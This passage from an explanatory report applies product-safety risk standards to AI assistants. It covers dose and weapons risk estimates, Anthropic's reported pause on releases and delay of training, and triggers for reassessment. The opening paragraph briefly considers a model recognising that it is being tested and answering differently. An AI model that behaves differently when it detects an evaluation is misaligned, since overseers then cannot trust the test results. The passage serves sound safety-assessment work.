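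This problem affects the dose estimate less. A model can't recall a dose it never learned because it recognises a test, although it might read the question more carefully. The maker can also check the test result against real conversations, since dangerous dose answers turn up in ordinary traffic. Genuine weapons requests are too rare for this check, so the weapons estimates, which are already the weakest, also depend most on tests.

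### The decision not to release

If the risk is still too high after all three steps, the designer can narrow the product's limits and start again, or keep the product off the market. Teichmann reads the AI Act as requiring that a high-risk system stay off the market if its remaining risk is unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures.

Anthropic took this course at the end of November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. In the terms of the machinery standards, the company judged that a step-two safeguard was not yet good enough for its next products.

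In the same announcement, Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Delaying training postpones the creation of a hazard, unlike a pause in release, which keeps a finished model away from the public.

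In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced both decisions, Amodei accepts that the risks can never be reduced to zero. He argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's pause is voluntary, because the company decides for itself when its filters are good enough. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants the training or deployment of models blocked if they pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

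A pause is more convincing if the company writes down in advance what would end it, such as a maximum miss rate on disguised requests and a maximum rate of false refusals. Otherwise commercial pressure can influence what counts as an improvement. An assessor should also ask why the existing filters are adequate for the models already on sale. The answer may be that those models are less capable, but the company should have tests to show it.

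### What should reopen an assessment

An assessment can go out of date even if nobody changes the product. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the tolerable level of risk needs review when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement economically feasible. If a competitor's cheap dose checker halves the remaining errors, a risk that was tolerable last year may no longer be tolerable.

Changes to the product are easier to spot. A new model version, tool or edition of the dose table should reopen the calculation, and so should a change in any other input. If the number of questions doubles, the number of people harmed also doubles, even though the assistant answers exactly as before. Logs may also show a use that the limits statement left out, such as vets asking about doses for dogs. A newly published way to bypass the safeguards should trigger an immediate review.

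The maker should set numerical triggers in advance rather than wait for injuries. The pharmacy tool harms about one person every four years, so a clean record over its first months is weak evidence that it is safe. A tool ten times as dangerous would still have about a 30 percent chance of harming nobody in six months, but it would produce about 200 dangerous results a month instead of 20. If pharmacists report the ones they catch, the maker could notice the difference within weeks.
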